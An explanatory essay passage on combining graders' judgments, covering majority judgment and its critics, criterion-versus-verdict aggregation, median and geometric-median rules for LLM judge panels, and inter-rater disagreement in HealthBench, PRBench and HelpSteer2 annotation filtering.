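A third advantage is that exaggeration has less effect. If one of answer A's graders switches from Good to Poor, the mean falls from 3 to 2.6 but the median doesn't move. A voter who wants a candidate's final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion therefore can't do better than to grade honestly. Voters who care more about who wins may still have reason to exaggerate, and no reasonable voting rule removes every such incentive, but majority judgment limits what they can do. In Orsay, a voter who preferred Royal to Bayrou might have been able to improve Royal's result or damage Bayrou's, but never both. Balinski and Laraki worked out a scenario in which 38% of the Royal supporters who could have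 affected the result exaggerated their grades, and Bayrou still finished narrowly ahead.

### What the method assumes

The median frees the method from numerical codings, but makes it depend on how generous each grader is. Suppose three graders judge two answers:

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| B | Very good | Fair | Fair | Fair |

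A wins. Now suppose that Grader 2 has the same opinions but uses kinder words, and says Excellent for A and Very good for B:

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Excellent | Good | Good |
| B | Very good | Very good | Fair | Very good |

B wins, although nobody's order has changed and two of the three graders still prefer A. The mean would have kept A ahead in both cases. Grader 2 moved both answers up by two steps, which adds the same amount to each average. So a uniformly generous grader doesn't change the order of the means, as long as they grade every option and the steps are equal in size. The median doesn't require equal steps, but it does require Good to mark the same level of merit for everyone.

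Without that shared meaning, Arrow's theorem applies again. If the only reliable information in a person's grades is the order in which they put the options, the result should stay the same whenever graders change their words but keep their order. A rule that meets this condition uses only rankings, which is the case Arrow's theorem covers. Balinski and Laraki accept this, and read the theorem as showing that without a common language there can be no meaningful final grades. The theorem doesn't apply to grades with a shared meaning because they contain information that rankings lack.

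### Is there a common language?

Balinski and Laraki's summary of their book *Majority Judgment* draws on competitions in wine, sport and music, where judges have long graded each competitor instead of ranking them all. The International Chopin Piano Competition has used a number scale since 1927. Figure skating, gymnastics and diving have written rules for awarding points, and judges learn the scale by using it. According to Balinski and Laraki, this common language lets professional judges know exactly what a colleague means by giving a dive 8.5, even if they disagree with the grade.

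Most voters lack these judges' training, rules and years of practice. The Orsay experiment tested whether ordinary people could share a scale too. French schoolchildren know all the grades except To reject from their own schoolwork. After voting officially, 1,752 of the 2,360 voters in the three precincts filled in the experimental ballot, and 1,733 of the ballots were valid. Most participants took only about a minute to grade all twelve candidates. A third of the participants gave their highest grade to more than one candidate, which an ordinary ballot would not have let them do.

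To check whether voters used the words in the same way, Balinski and Laraki counted how often each grade appeared on an average ballot:

| Grade | 1st precinct | 6th precinct | 12th precinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Very good | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Good | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Acceptable | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Poor | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| To reject | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

Voters gave each grade almost as often in one precinct as in another, even though the precincts favoured different candidates. Random samples of 50 or 100 ballots also looked alike. Balinski and Laraki conclude that the grades formed a common language.

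The figures support only the weaker conclusion that no precinct was much more generous than another. If half the voters in every precinct were generous and half were harsh, the three columns would still match. Random samples from one pile of ballots will resemble each other whatever the words mean. The grades also predicted the second round of the election well. They gave Royal 52.3% against Sarkozy in these precincts, and she received 51.3%. But the prediction depended only on which of the two candidates each voter had graded higher, so it tests whether voters' grades matched their own preferences, not whether Good meant the same to different people.

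An election can probably still work when some voters attach their own meanings to the grades. If generous voters are spread evenly among the candidates' supporters, they raise every candidate's median and may not change the ranking. A panel of three is too small to rely on differences evening out this way, as the example of Grader 2 showed.

### Objections and replies

Felsenthal and Machover's *The Majority Judgement voting procedure* (2008) is an early critical evaluation of majority judgment. Laraki names them among the critics who focus on two objections: a candidate whom most voters prefer to every rival can lose, and people can get a worse result by voting than by staying home.

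The economist Jean-François Laslier illustrates the first objection with an extreme case. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, imagines 101 voters who grade two candidates out of 20:

| Voters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

The median grade is 9 for A and 10 for B, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A by a wide margin.

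Laraki replies that preferences between pairs of candidates are a poor standard to begin with. Suppose voters grade two candidates like this:

| Voters | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Excellent | Acceptable |
| 30% | Excellent | Inadequate |
| 36% | Acceptable | Excellent |
| 24% | Inadequate | Acceptable |

Candidate B beats candidate A by 60% to 40% in a direct vote. But A has more grades of Excellent (40% against 36%), more of Acceptable (36% against 34%) and fewer of Inadequate. Laraki calls this the domination paradox and says that any good voting method must elect A.

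If the grades are comparable, this is a strong argument against always following the majority, but it doesn't justify the result in Laslier's case. When each candidate's grades are sorted from best to worst, A has the better grade in 100 of the 101 positions. B wins because it has the better grade in the middle position, which is the median. Laslier objects that voters who report how strongly they feel will expect that strength to count, and the median mostly ignores it.

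Another of Laslier's examples shows how much can depend on small differences in harshness. In a simplified version of the 2000 election, 49% of voters give Gore 20, Nader 6 and Bush 0. Another 3% give Nader 20, Gore 4 and Bush 0, and the remaining 48% give Bush 20, Gore 2 and Nader 0. The medians are 6 for Nader, 4 for Gore and 0 for Bush, so Nader becomes president although only 3% of voters rank him first. He wins because Gore's supporters gave him a 6, while his own supporters gave Gore a 4. Laslier presents this as a case of a minor candidate spoiling the election. It is a strange way to choose a winner, but it doesn't contradict the claim about adding options, since Gore stays ahead of Bush with or without Nader.

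The second objection is the no-show paradox. In an example that Laslier adapts from earlier work, nine friends grade two restaurants and choose A, whose median grade is Quite good, over B, whose median is Acceptable. Two more friends arrive and grade A Excellent and B Very good. Their votes leave A's median unchanged but raise B's to Good, because B had no grades between Good and Acceptable. The group now chooses B, although the latecomers preferred A and would have gotten it by not voting.

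Laraki points out that every method that always elects a candidate who wins every head-to-head vote also suffers from the no-show paradox, so critics can't fairly demand that majority judgment meet both standards. Adding up points avoids the paradox but needs an interval scale and is easier to manipulate. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, prove that the paradox can't arise with only three grades and consider it practically impossible even with more. That may be right for a national election, but the restaurant example needed only eleven people, and adding two judges to a small panel could produce the same paradox.

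A third objection concerns the method's central assumption. Laslier doubts that all voters mean the same thing by an acceptable candidate and thinks this is impossible to verify, although he grants it for the sake of his other arguments. Laraki answers that other ballots are no better. Of two voters who rank a candidate first, one may consider the candidate excellent and the other mediocre, so two grades of Excellent have more in common than two first places. This is plausible, but rules based on rankings use only the order, which has the same meaning for everyone, and never treat two first places as equal amounts of merit. Majority judgment also depends on what the grades mean, so it is more vulnerable if voters don't share that meaning.

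Graders may also be unsure of their own grades. In *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, Laraki and Varloot (2021) extend majority judgment so that a voter can say, for instance, that a candidate has a 60% chance of being a great president and a 40% chance of being a terrible one. The extended method still avoids the paradoxes of Arrow and Condorcet. It would suit an LLM judge that assigns a probability to each grade, but it too assumes that the grades mean the same thing to every grader.

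### Combining people and combining criteria

Even a perfect common language leaves one conflict unsolved. Suppose an answer must meet two criteria to pass, and three graders check it:

| Grader | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | pass |
| 2 | yes | no | fail |
| 3 | no | yes | fail |
| Majority | yes | yes | fail |

The answer passes if the panel votes on each criterion but fails if the panel votes on the overall verdict. This can happen even when all three graders understand the criteria in exactly the same way.

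Legal scholars know this problem from courts with several judges. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes a case that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager used. A plaintiff should win only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, the second finds no contract but thinks the defendant would have broken one, and the third finds both. A majority supports each reason for ruling for the plaintiff, but a majority also rules for the defendant. Much of the legal literature on this problem concerns when a court should vote on the reasons and when it should vote on the verdict.

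A rubric with more criteria can make the conflict worse. If a rubric has three required criteria and each of three graders rejects a different one, every criterion passes by two votes to one, even though all three graders think the answer should fail.

Anyone who runs a panel on a rubric therefore has to choose the order of the steps. Voting on each criterion first makes sense if the graders' disagreements are mostly isolated mistakes, such as missing a fact in a long answer, because the other two graders can outvote each mistake. It also produces a verdict that follows from the stated reasons. Voting on overall verdicts is more cautious and makes more sense if each grader has noticed a real defect that the others overlooked.

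The order also matters for partial credit. If the two criteria above are worth half a point each, voting on each criterion gives the answer a score of 1.0, while the median of the graders' totals (1.0, 0.5 and 0.5) is 0.5. Using means gives 0.67 in either order, and the order makes no difference to the mean for any weighted sum of criteria. A developer who switches from means to medians therefore has to choose whether to combine the graders or the criteria first.

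The arguments for the median are also about people, and they don't apply well to criteria. Giving every voter an equal say is fair, but few people would give correctness and tone equal weight. The median of an answer's grades on five criteria could be Good even if its grade for correctness was Poor.

### What grading pipelines do

Most of the systems described in earlier sections average judgments, whether from several people or from repeated runs of one model. LLM juries, which are panels of several models that grade independently, also use averaging. According to *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), the method that established such juries in 2024 takes the mean of the judges' scores, as do later versions.

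*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal advice, takes the median of three judges' scores so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't move the result far. The model being tested interviews a simulated client and writes a legal memo. The judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each decide item by item whether, for example, the model asked a necessary question, and a judge's score is the share of items met. Judges don't score models from their own developer, and when only two judges remain, the benchmark uses the mean.

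To see whether the rule mattered, they compared the median with the mean on 168,383 sets of three scores. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| What the judges scored | Average difference | Share differing by more than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the facts | 0.037 | 27.3% |
| Asking the right questions | 0.061 | 50.3% |
| Treating the facts correctly | 0.035 | 25.9% |
| Resolving the legal issues | 0.066 | 51.3% |
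| Supporting its claims | 0.037 | 28.7% |

The median and the mean differed most on the two measures that call for the most professional judgment. In the extreme case, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues object that no judge gave a score of 0.67. That is true, but the mean reflects the one judge's dissent. This could be useful in training, because the policy learns nothing from answers that all get the same reward.

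The comparison shows that the choice of rule affects individual scores, but it does not show which rule is more accurate. Taking the median of the scores is also not the same as taking a majority vote on each item, although Zhang and colleagues present it as the equivalent of majority voting for continuous scores. In the example with two criteria, the median score was 0.5 even though majorities accepted both items.

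Acharya and colleagues at Amazon Web Services argue for a different robust average, out of concern about judges that fail outright. A judge may write a reply that the software can't read, which then counts as zero on every attribute, or may give everything top marks. Unreadable replies made up 0.6% of the total on HelpSteer2, but one small judge produced them for 33% of its HelpSteer3 items. A single wildly wrong score shifts the mean by its error divided by the number of judges.

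Their method, RoPoLL, treats each judge's grades on all the attributes as one point in space and finds the geometric median, the point z with the smallest total distance to the judges' points yᵢ:

z = argmin Σᵢ ‖z − yᵢ‖

With one attribute and an odd number of judges, the geometric median is the ordinary median. With several attributes, it can limit the influence of unusual combinations of grades. Suppose the right grades on two attributes are 2.5 and 2.5 out of 5, and a faulty judge gives 0 and 5. Each grade is possible alone, but the pair is far from what the other judges gave, so the geometric median gives it less influence than the mean would. For the three graders above, the geometric median is about 0.79 on each criterion, between the results of voting on each criterion and averaging.

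To test the method, the researchers ran 13 open models as judges on HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, formed panels of three, and replaced some of the scores with faulty ones. When they replaced 30% of the HelpSteer2 scores with random mixtures of the lowest and highest grades, the typical error of one small panel was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. The two rules performed similarly when the faulty scores were zeros or reversed grades. The largest gains, of up to 540 times, came when the fake scores were far outside the scale, and a simple range check would have caught those scores.

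With no added faults, the geometric median's error was up to 6.4% higher than the mean's, though the difference was usually less than 1%. With unbiased noise instead of faults, the mean was slightly better. The choice between them therefore depends on whether judges fail badly or are just imprecise.

No way of combining scores helps much if the judges share their mistakes. On HelpSteer2 the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49. Acharya and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

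N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

where N is the number of judges and γ is the correlation. Three judges are then worth about 1.5 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2. On UltraFeedback, where the correlation was 0.71, three are worth about 1.2.

RoPoLL also loses the median's original advantage. It measures distances between grades, so changing the code for Excellent from 5 to 6 can change the result. It also assumes that every answer has a true score, which makes a judge far from the others look faulty, but Balinski and Laraki's voters had no true grade for Bayrou to discover. If three people grade a joke and one finds it offensive, the geometric median will reduce that person's influence just as it would for a judge whose reply the software couldn't read.

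## Do graders who share a rubric agree?

Majority judgment depends on voters meaning the same thing by each grade, and the usual way to bring graders closer to agreement is to give them written criteria. But each grader still has to decide what the criteria require of a particular answer, a problem teachers faced long before language models existed.

### Essays and exam answers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 readers grade the same 300 essays by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers gave them no shared criteria, because they wanted to see how people grade when left to themselves. Of the nine possible grades, every essay received at least five different ones, and 94% of the essays received at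 least seven.

These figures make the disagreement look worse than it was, since a few eccentric readers out of 53 can spread an essay's grades over most of the scale. The typical correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better guide. It means that one reader's grades explained only about a tenth of the variance in another's. However, the researchers also found a substantial core of agreement about the essays' general merit, and averaging brings this out. If the correlation between any two readers is ρ, the average grades of two separate panels of N readers have a correlation of

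Nρ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.31, the reliability of the panel's average score is 0.57 for three graders and 0.96 for 53, so a large panel's average can be very stable even though its members often disagree.

More than half of the variation in grades was random or specific to one reader. Most of the systematic differences came from five "schools of thought", which *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. Two careful readers can give the same essay different grades if one cares most about ideas and the other cares most about mechanics.

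Diederich later turned these findings into a weighted scale with eight criteria. According to Haswell, Diederich meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences, but other people used it to mark papers. Critics have objected that the 1961 study was meant to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. Haswell used to be one of these critics but now thinks they misjudged Diederich's aims. Teachers who share a vocabulary can still disagree about an essay, whereas a marking scheme has to produce a single score.

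Later research suggests that rubrics help graders agree more closely. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) concluded that rubrics can lead to "a relatively common interpretation of student performance". They also identified the clarity of a rubric's language as a central concern and called for more rigorous studies.

Graders who have a rubric may also ignore it. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined 1,240 answers to college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had graded against yes-or-no criteria. On one question, the assistants had flagged 15 answers as simply correct. Thirteen of these received the full nine points, even though every criterion was recorded as unmet. The assistants had apparently judged the answers as a whole without using the criteria. They had also adjusted the total by one or two points for 51 of the 298 answers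 to this question. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell that some had little to do with the rubric.

### Physicians with the same criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, allows a much larger test. The physicians who wrote its 48,562 criteria gave each one between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer gains 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one (both quoted in Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*). GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

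Most of the criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 apply to many. Physicians judged whether answers met these shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of their judgments, which cover 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of these pairs.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Of their verdicts, 77% were "met", and two physicians voting at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so kappa is a little under 0.4.

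To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each verdict as 1 for met or 0 for not met, and modelled it as

verdict = average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07, so most physicians passed answers at a rate within about 7 percentage points of the average, after adjusting for the criteria they applied. Few were consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Consistently generous graders, who can change the result under majority judgment, were therefore not the main problem here.

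The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers that both physicians recognised, as when they agree that one answer meets a criterion and another doesn't. The split rate gives a rough estimate of the disagreement. When two people give verdicts of 0 or 1, the variance within cases is half the split rate, or about 0.11 here, which is roughly 60% of the total variance. So about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points reflect physicians disagreeing about a particular answer, and a little over 20 reflect differences between answers.

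Some criteria were much easier to meet than others, but physicians disagreed about nearly all of them. Which criterion they were grading explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Criteria with more evaluative wording drew slightly more disagreement, though this explained only about 1% of the variation. These results suggest that rewriting a few bad criteria would not help much. The study covered only these 34 criteria, so it can't show whether a very different kind would do better.

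Physicians disagreed most often on borderline answers. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of passing verdicts. Physicians split on 38.5% of cases where that share was below half, and on 1.9% of cases where it was above 94%. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because physicians can't split often on answers that nearly all of them pass. The pattern was weaker but still present when the researchers excluded a case's own verdicts from the measure.

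Suppose a criterion requires an answer to tell the patient when to seek urgent care, and the answer says, "Keep an eye on it and see someone if you're worried." One physician may accept this as a warning, while another may object that it names no symptoms and conveys no urgency. They could agree about what a good warning looks like and still disagree about whether this one meets the criterion.

### Missing details and unsettled medicine

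For 711 of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether anything important was uncertain. This allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare three kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing uncertain | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine itself is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Details are missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

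Missing or ambiguous information raised the odds of a split (the chance of a split divided by the chance of agreement) about 2.5 times, from 0.15 when nothing was uncertain to 0.39. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

A likely reason is that physicians fill in missing details differently. If a user asks whether a temperature of 38.5°C is dangerous but doesn't say who has it, one physician may picture a newborn and another a healthy adult. Advice that is sensible for the adult could be reckless for the newborn. When the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, both physicians can know this and check whether the answer reflects it. The study didn't test this explanation, and the gap may partly come from the criteria. For incomplete questions, physicians may have judged whether the answer included a request for the missing details, which could be harder to agree on.

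More complete conversations would probably reduce disagreement, but not by much, since the kind of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Some of the rest may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently on another day. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate this inconsistency from stable differences of opinion. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding.

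GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians slightly more than they agree with one another. On a sample of 3,000 judgments, Agnoli and colleagues measured macro-F1 scores of 0.707 between the model and physicians and 0.681 between physicians. This doesn't make the model a better judge of medical answers, because a grader can get higher agreement by always giving the usual verdict. Suppose each physician independently gives that verdict 87% of the time. Two physicians will then agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), which is close to the rate in HealthBench. A grader that always gave the usual verdict would agree with each physician 87% of the time, even on cases where that verdict was wrong.

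### Agreeing that a criterion is right

Graders can accept a criterion and still disagree about which answers meet it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement both on the criteria and on whether answers met them. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in law and finance, and 182 professionals wrote 19,356 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion had to cover exactly one point, include all the information needed to apply it, and be objective enough for most readers to reach the same verdict. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke these rules.

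An independent expert then marked each criterion as valid or not, and experts agreed on validity 93.9% of the time. For 101 of the tasks, two experts also judged which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.589.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because only kappa corrects for chance agreement. If the answers met about half the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 would correspond to roughly 79% agreement, so the experts would still have disagreed on verdicts far more often than on validity.

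Accepting a criterion is also easier than applying it. An expert who reads "The answer explains the main tax risks" before seeing any answers will probably consider it reasonable. Graders have to decide whether two risks are enough, or whether a passing mention counts as an explanation, only once they have an actual answer. The validity check also came after the review, when other experts had already had a chance to fix or remove poor criteria. A high approval rate is good evidence that a rubric's requirements are sensible, but weak evidence that graders will apply them the same way.

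Graders sometimes rely on a convention that isn't in the rubric. One chemistry question that Rao and Callison-Burch studied had a two-point criterion for fully explaining a relationship and a one-point criterion for partially explaining it. On the partial criterion, Gemini 3 Flash matched the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit where they hadn't. The assistants may have used the partial criterion only for answers that had failed the full one, but if the rubric is read literally, a full explanation meets both. A note saying that an answer can't earn both would remove the ambiguity.

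Rao and Callison-Burch also looked at which types of criterion cause disagreement, using two LLM judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria that AI researchers had written. They disagreed on 21.5% of the verdicts:

| What the criterion asks for | Pairs of verdicts | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
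| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| A mention of something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

The high rate of disagreement about critical analysis fits the idea that judges disagree more when a criterion calls for more judgment, but the rest of the table gives this idea little support. Judges disagreed about mentions, which sound easy to check, as often as they did overall, and they disagreed least about depth, which sounds vague. However, the researchers sorted the criteria by keyword, a criterion could belong to several types, and the figure for lists rests on only four disagreements.

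Unlike the physicians, the two models differed consistently in strictness. In 452 of their 600 disagreements, Gemini counted the criterion as met and Claude did not. Scores from different judges therefore aren't interchangeable, even when the reports and rubrics are the same. OpenAI's research system scored 0.77 out of 1 with Gemini as the judge and 0.62 with Claude. Both judges ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 research questions.

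### Raising agreement by deleting judgments

A dataset can have high agreement even if its graders often disagreed. Suppose five people grade answers without reading them, each tossing a coin to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. At least three of the five coins must match. If the developer keeps three matching verdicts for every answer and deletes the other two, the remaining verdicts agree perfectly and kappa is 1.

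NVIDIA's annotators did read the answers, but the company's filters work in a similar way. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five people compare each pair of responses, on a scale from −3, for "Response 1 is much better", to +3, for "Response 2 is much better". The filtering described earlier raised their agreement, and a further step raised it again:

| Judgments included | Weighted kappa |
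|---|---|
| All preferences | 0.489 |
| The three most similar for each pair, without the 10% of pairs on which those three were more than 2 points apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

Wang and colleagues give an example with judgments of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where two people preferred Response 1 and two preferred Response 2. The filter first drops the −3, which was the strongest vote for Response 1. The remaining three judgments still span 4 points, so the filter discards the whole pair. If the judgments had been −3, 1, 2 and 3, the filter would have kept the last three and recorded that Response 2 was better, leaving no sign in the final data that someone had found Response 1 much better.

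The last step removes pairs where people saw little difference between the responses and didn't agree on which was better. Dropping close pairs raises kappa even if the graders are no more reliable, because clear-cut pairs are easier to agree on. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs, compared with 10,681 in HelpSteer2.

For the attribute grades in HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues began with three annotators per answer. If their helpfulness grades differed by more than 2 points on the 0-to-4 scale, two more people graded the answer. Answers had 3.41 annotators on average, so if every answer had either three or five, about a fifth needed the extra two. The researchers then kept the grades from the three annotators who agreed most closely.

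The two extra annotators can reverse the result. Suppose the first three grades are 4, 4 and 1, which average 3.0, and the extra annotators give 1 and 2. All five grades average 2.4, but the final score uses only the closest three, 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.3. The answer would be recorded as poor, and both grades of full marks would be left out.

Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also had people review every annotation at least twice. It removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. The researchers then dropped any prompt if the remaining helpfulness grades for either of its answers were more than 2 points apart, which removed about 10% of the samples. In total, Scale AI and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations.

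| Attribute | Kappa at first | After improvements | After the final filter | Gain from the final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 |

Some of the increase probably came from annotators interpreting the guidelines more consistently. During the project, NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether coherence should account for earlier turns of a conversation, and how to grade helpfulness when the instructions are unclear. But the figures after the improvements also reflect the removal of annotators and outlying grades, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

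The gains in the last column come only from deleting data. Because the filter used only helpfulness grades, it raised agreement on helpfulness and the closely related correctness grade much more than on verbosity or complexity. The coherence figures are low partly because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high here because most answers got a high grade (3.64 out of 4 on average).

### Error or dissent

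The researchers filtered the grades because they thought inconsistent data would interfere with training a reward model. Their results partly support this. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1 after training on the original HelpSteer, in which one person graded each answer. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the filtering can't explain the whole difference. But helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2 mostly follow correctness, and on a factual question an outlying grade often comes from someone who missed an error or misread the prompt, so a developer has good reason to leave such grades out.

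Other outlying grades are careful judgments by people who want something different. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences" and not just from misunderstandings. They describe the 2-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise. RewardBench is a poor test of whether that limit is right for matters of taste, because it counts only one answer in each pair as correct.

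A filter that keeps the grades closest to each other treats error and dissent the same way. Suppose one person in five would judge a joke unacceptable. If five people grade it and the developer keeps three matching verdicts, the joke is labelled unacceptable in only 5.8% of panels. If the joke is fine but one grader in five misreads it, the label is wrong in the same 5.8% of panels. The filter usually removes real disagreement in the first case and mistakes in the second, and the verdicts on that joke don't show which case applies. RLBFF's consensus filter has the same limitation when it discards criteria that only some annotators raised.

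Removing annotators who consistently disagree with others can do more harm than removing single grades, because it deletes a person's views on every answer they graded. These annotators may be careless, or they may be carefully applying an unusual standard. A developer could tell them apart by asking them to grade some answers again, since careful people would mostly repeat their earlier grades.

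Diederich and colleagues found another way to separate random variation from shared differences in standards. All 53 of their readers graded the same essays, so the researchers could see which readers tended to differ from the rest in the same direction. This would be hard to do with HelpSteer2, because Wang, Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators, who rarely graded the same answers as one another.

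Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping every verdict on each case, so that benchmark users can distinguish a model that made a mistake from one that agreed with the minority of physicians. Developers of training datasets could do the same. They have already paid for the judgments they filter out, and releasing them with anonymous annotator numbers would let other researchers check whether the dissenters were inconsistent, shared a standard, or came mostly from particular social groups.

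## Whose values does a rubric carry?

Someone's values can shape a model's training through the choice of criteria, their wording and weights, and the choice of graders. People or models make these choices before a developer decides which grades to delete.

Suppose a user wants help telling her father that she won't be home for the New Year. One rubric author might require the message to state her decision plainly, while another might require it to leave him room to object. Both might want it to be "respectful", but respect in Japanese and Korean depends partly on honorific forms, as Shan and Shao point out, so a criterion translated from English may not require the same thing. Authors who agree on the wording can still give clarity and warmth different weights. Two graders can then disagree about the same draft, and someone has to decide whose grade to use.

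### Who decides at each point

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, worked with members of three communities on rubrics for images of objects from their cultures. One rubric covers the guide cane, which blind people use to detect obstacles. The table compares it with HealthBench and with the medical rubrics that GPT-4o wrote for *Rubrics as Rewards*:

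| Decision | HealthBench | *Rubrics as Rewards* | Guide cane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing criteria | Physicians | GPT-4o, using a reference answer | Ten blind or low-vision people, then the researchers |
| Wording them | Physicians | GPT-4o | Researchers |
| Weighting them | Physicians | GPT-4o chose the labels, researchers set their numerical weights | Researchers, who required every criterion |
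| Choosing the grader | OpenAI chose GPT-4.1 | Researchers chose GPT-4o-mini | Researchers used a team member and, separately, GPT-4o |
| Settling disagreement | GPT-4.1's verdict stands | GPT-4o-mini's verdict stands | Researchers left out contested criteria |

A rubric that a model writes still reflects people's decisions, because the researchers wrote GPT-4o's instructions and gave it the reference answers. GPT-4o's training, which the researchers didn't control, influenced the rest.

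Patients don't appear in either medical column. Physicians know better than patients which dose is safe, but they don't necessarily know better how much detail a frightened person wants to read.

### Who grades, and how developers combine the grades

Graders' standards can vary with their gender, age, ethnicity or politics. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored 7-billion-parameter model wrote the answers, sometimes after being told to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

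Participants read a definition of each of five attributes, then used a five-step scale to say how far they agreed that an answer had it. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers. A statistical model then estimated how ratings varied with each characteristic of the participants while holding the others constant. It found seven significant differences:

| Group | Compared with | Attribute | Odds ratio |
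|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity and openness | 1.28 |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity and openness | 1.58 |
| Ages 51 to 60 | Ages 18 to 30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

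Ali and colleagues report that men had 18% lower odds than women of rating an answer as toxic, and that conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of rating one as emotionally aware. If half of women rated an answer as toxic, about 45% of men would. If half of liberals rated an answer as emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would.

The researchers made 70 such comparisons, so three or four would probably look significant by chance. The difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness has the weakest support of the seven. Country had no detectable effect on any attribute, and political views had none on toxicity.

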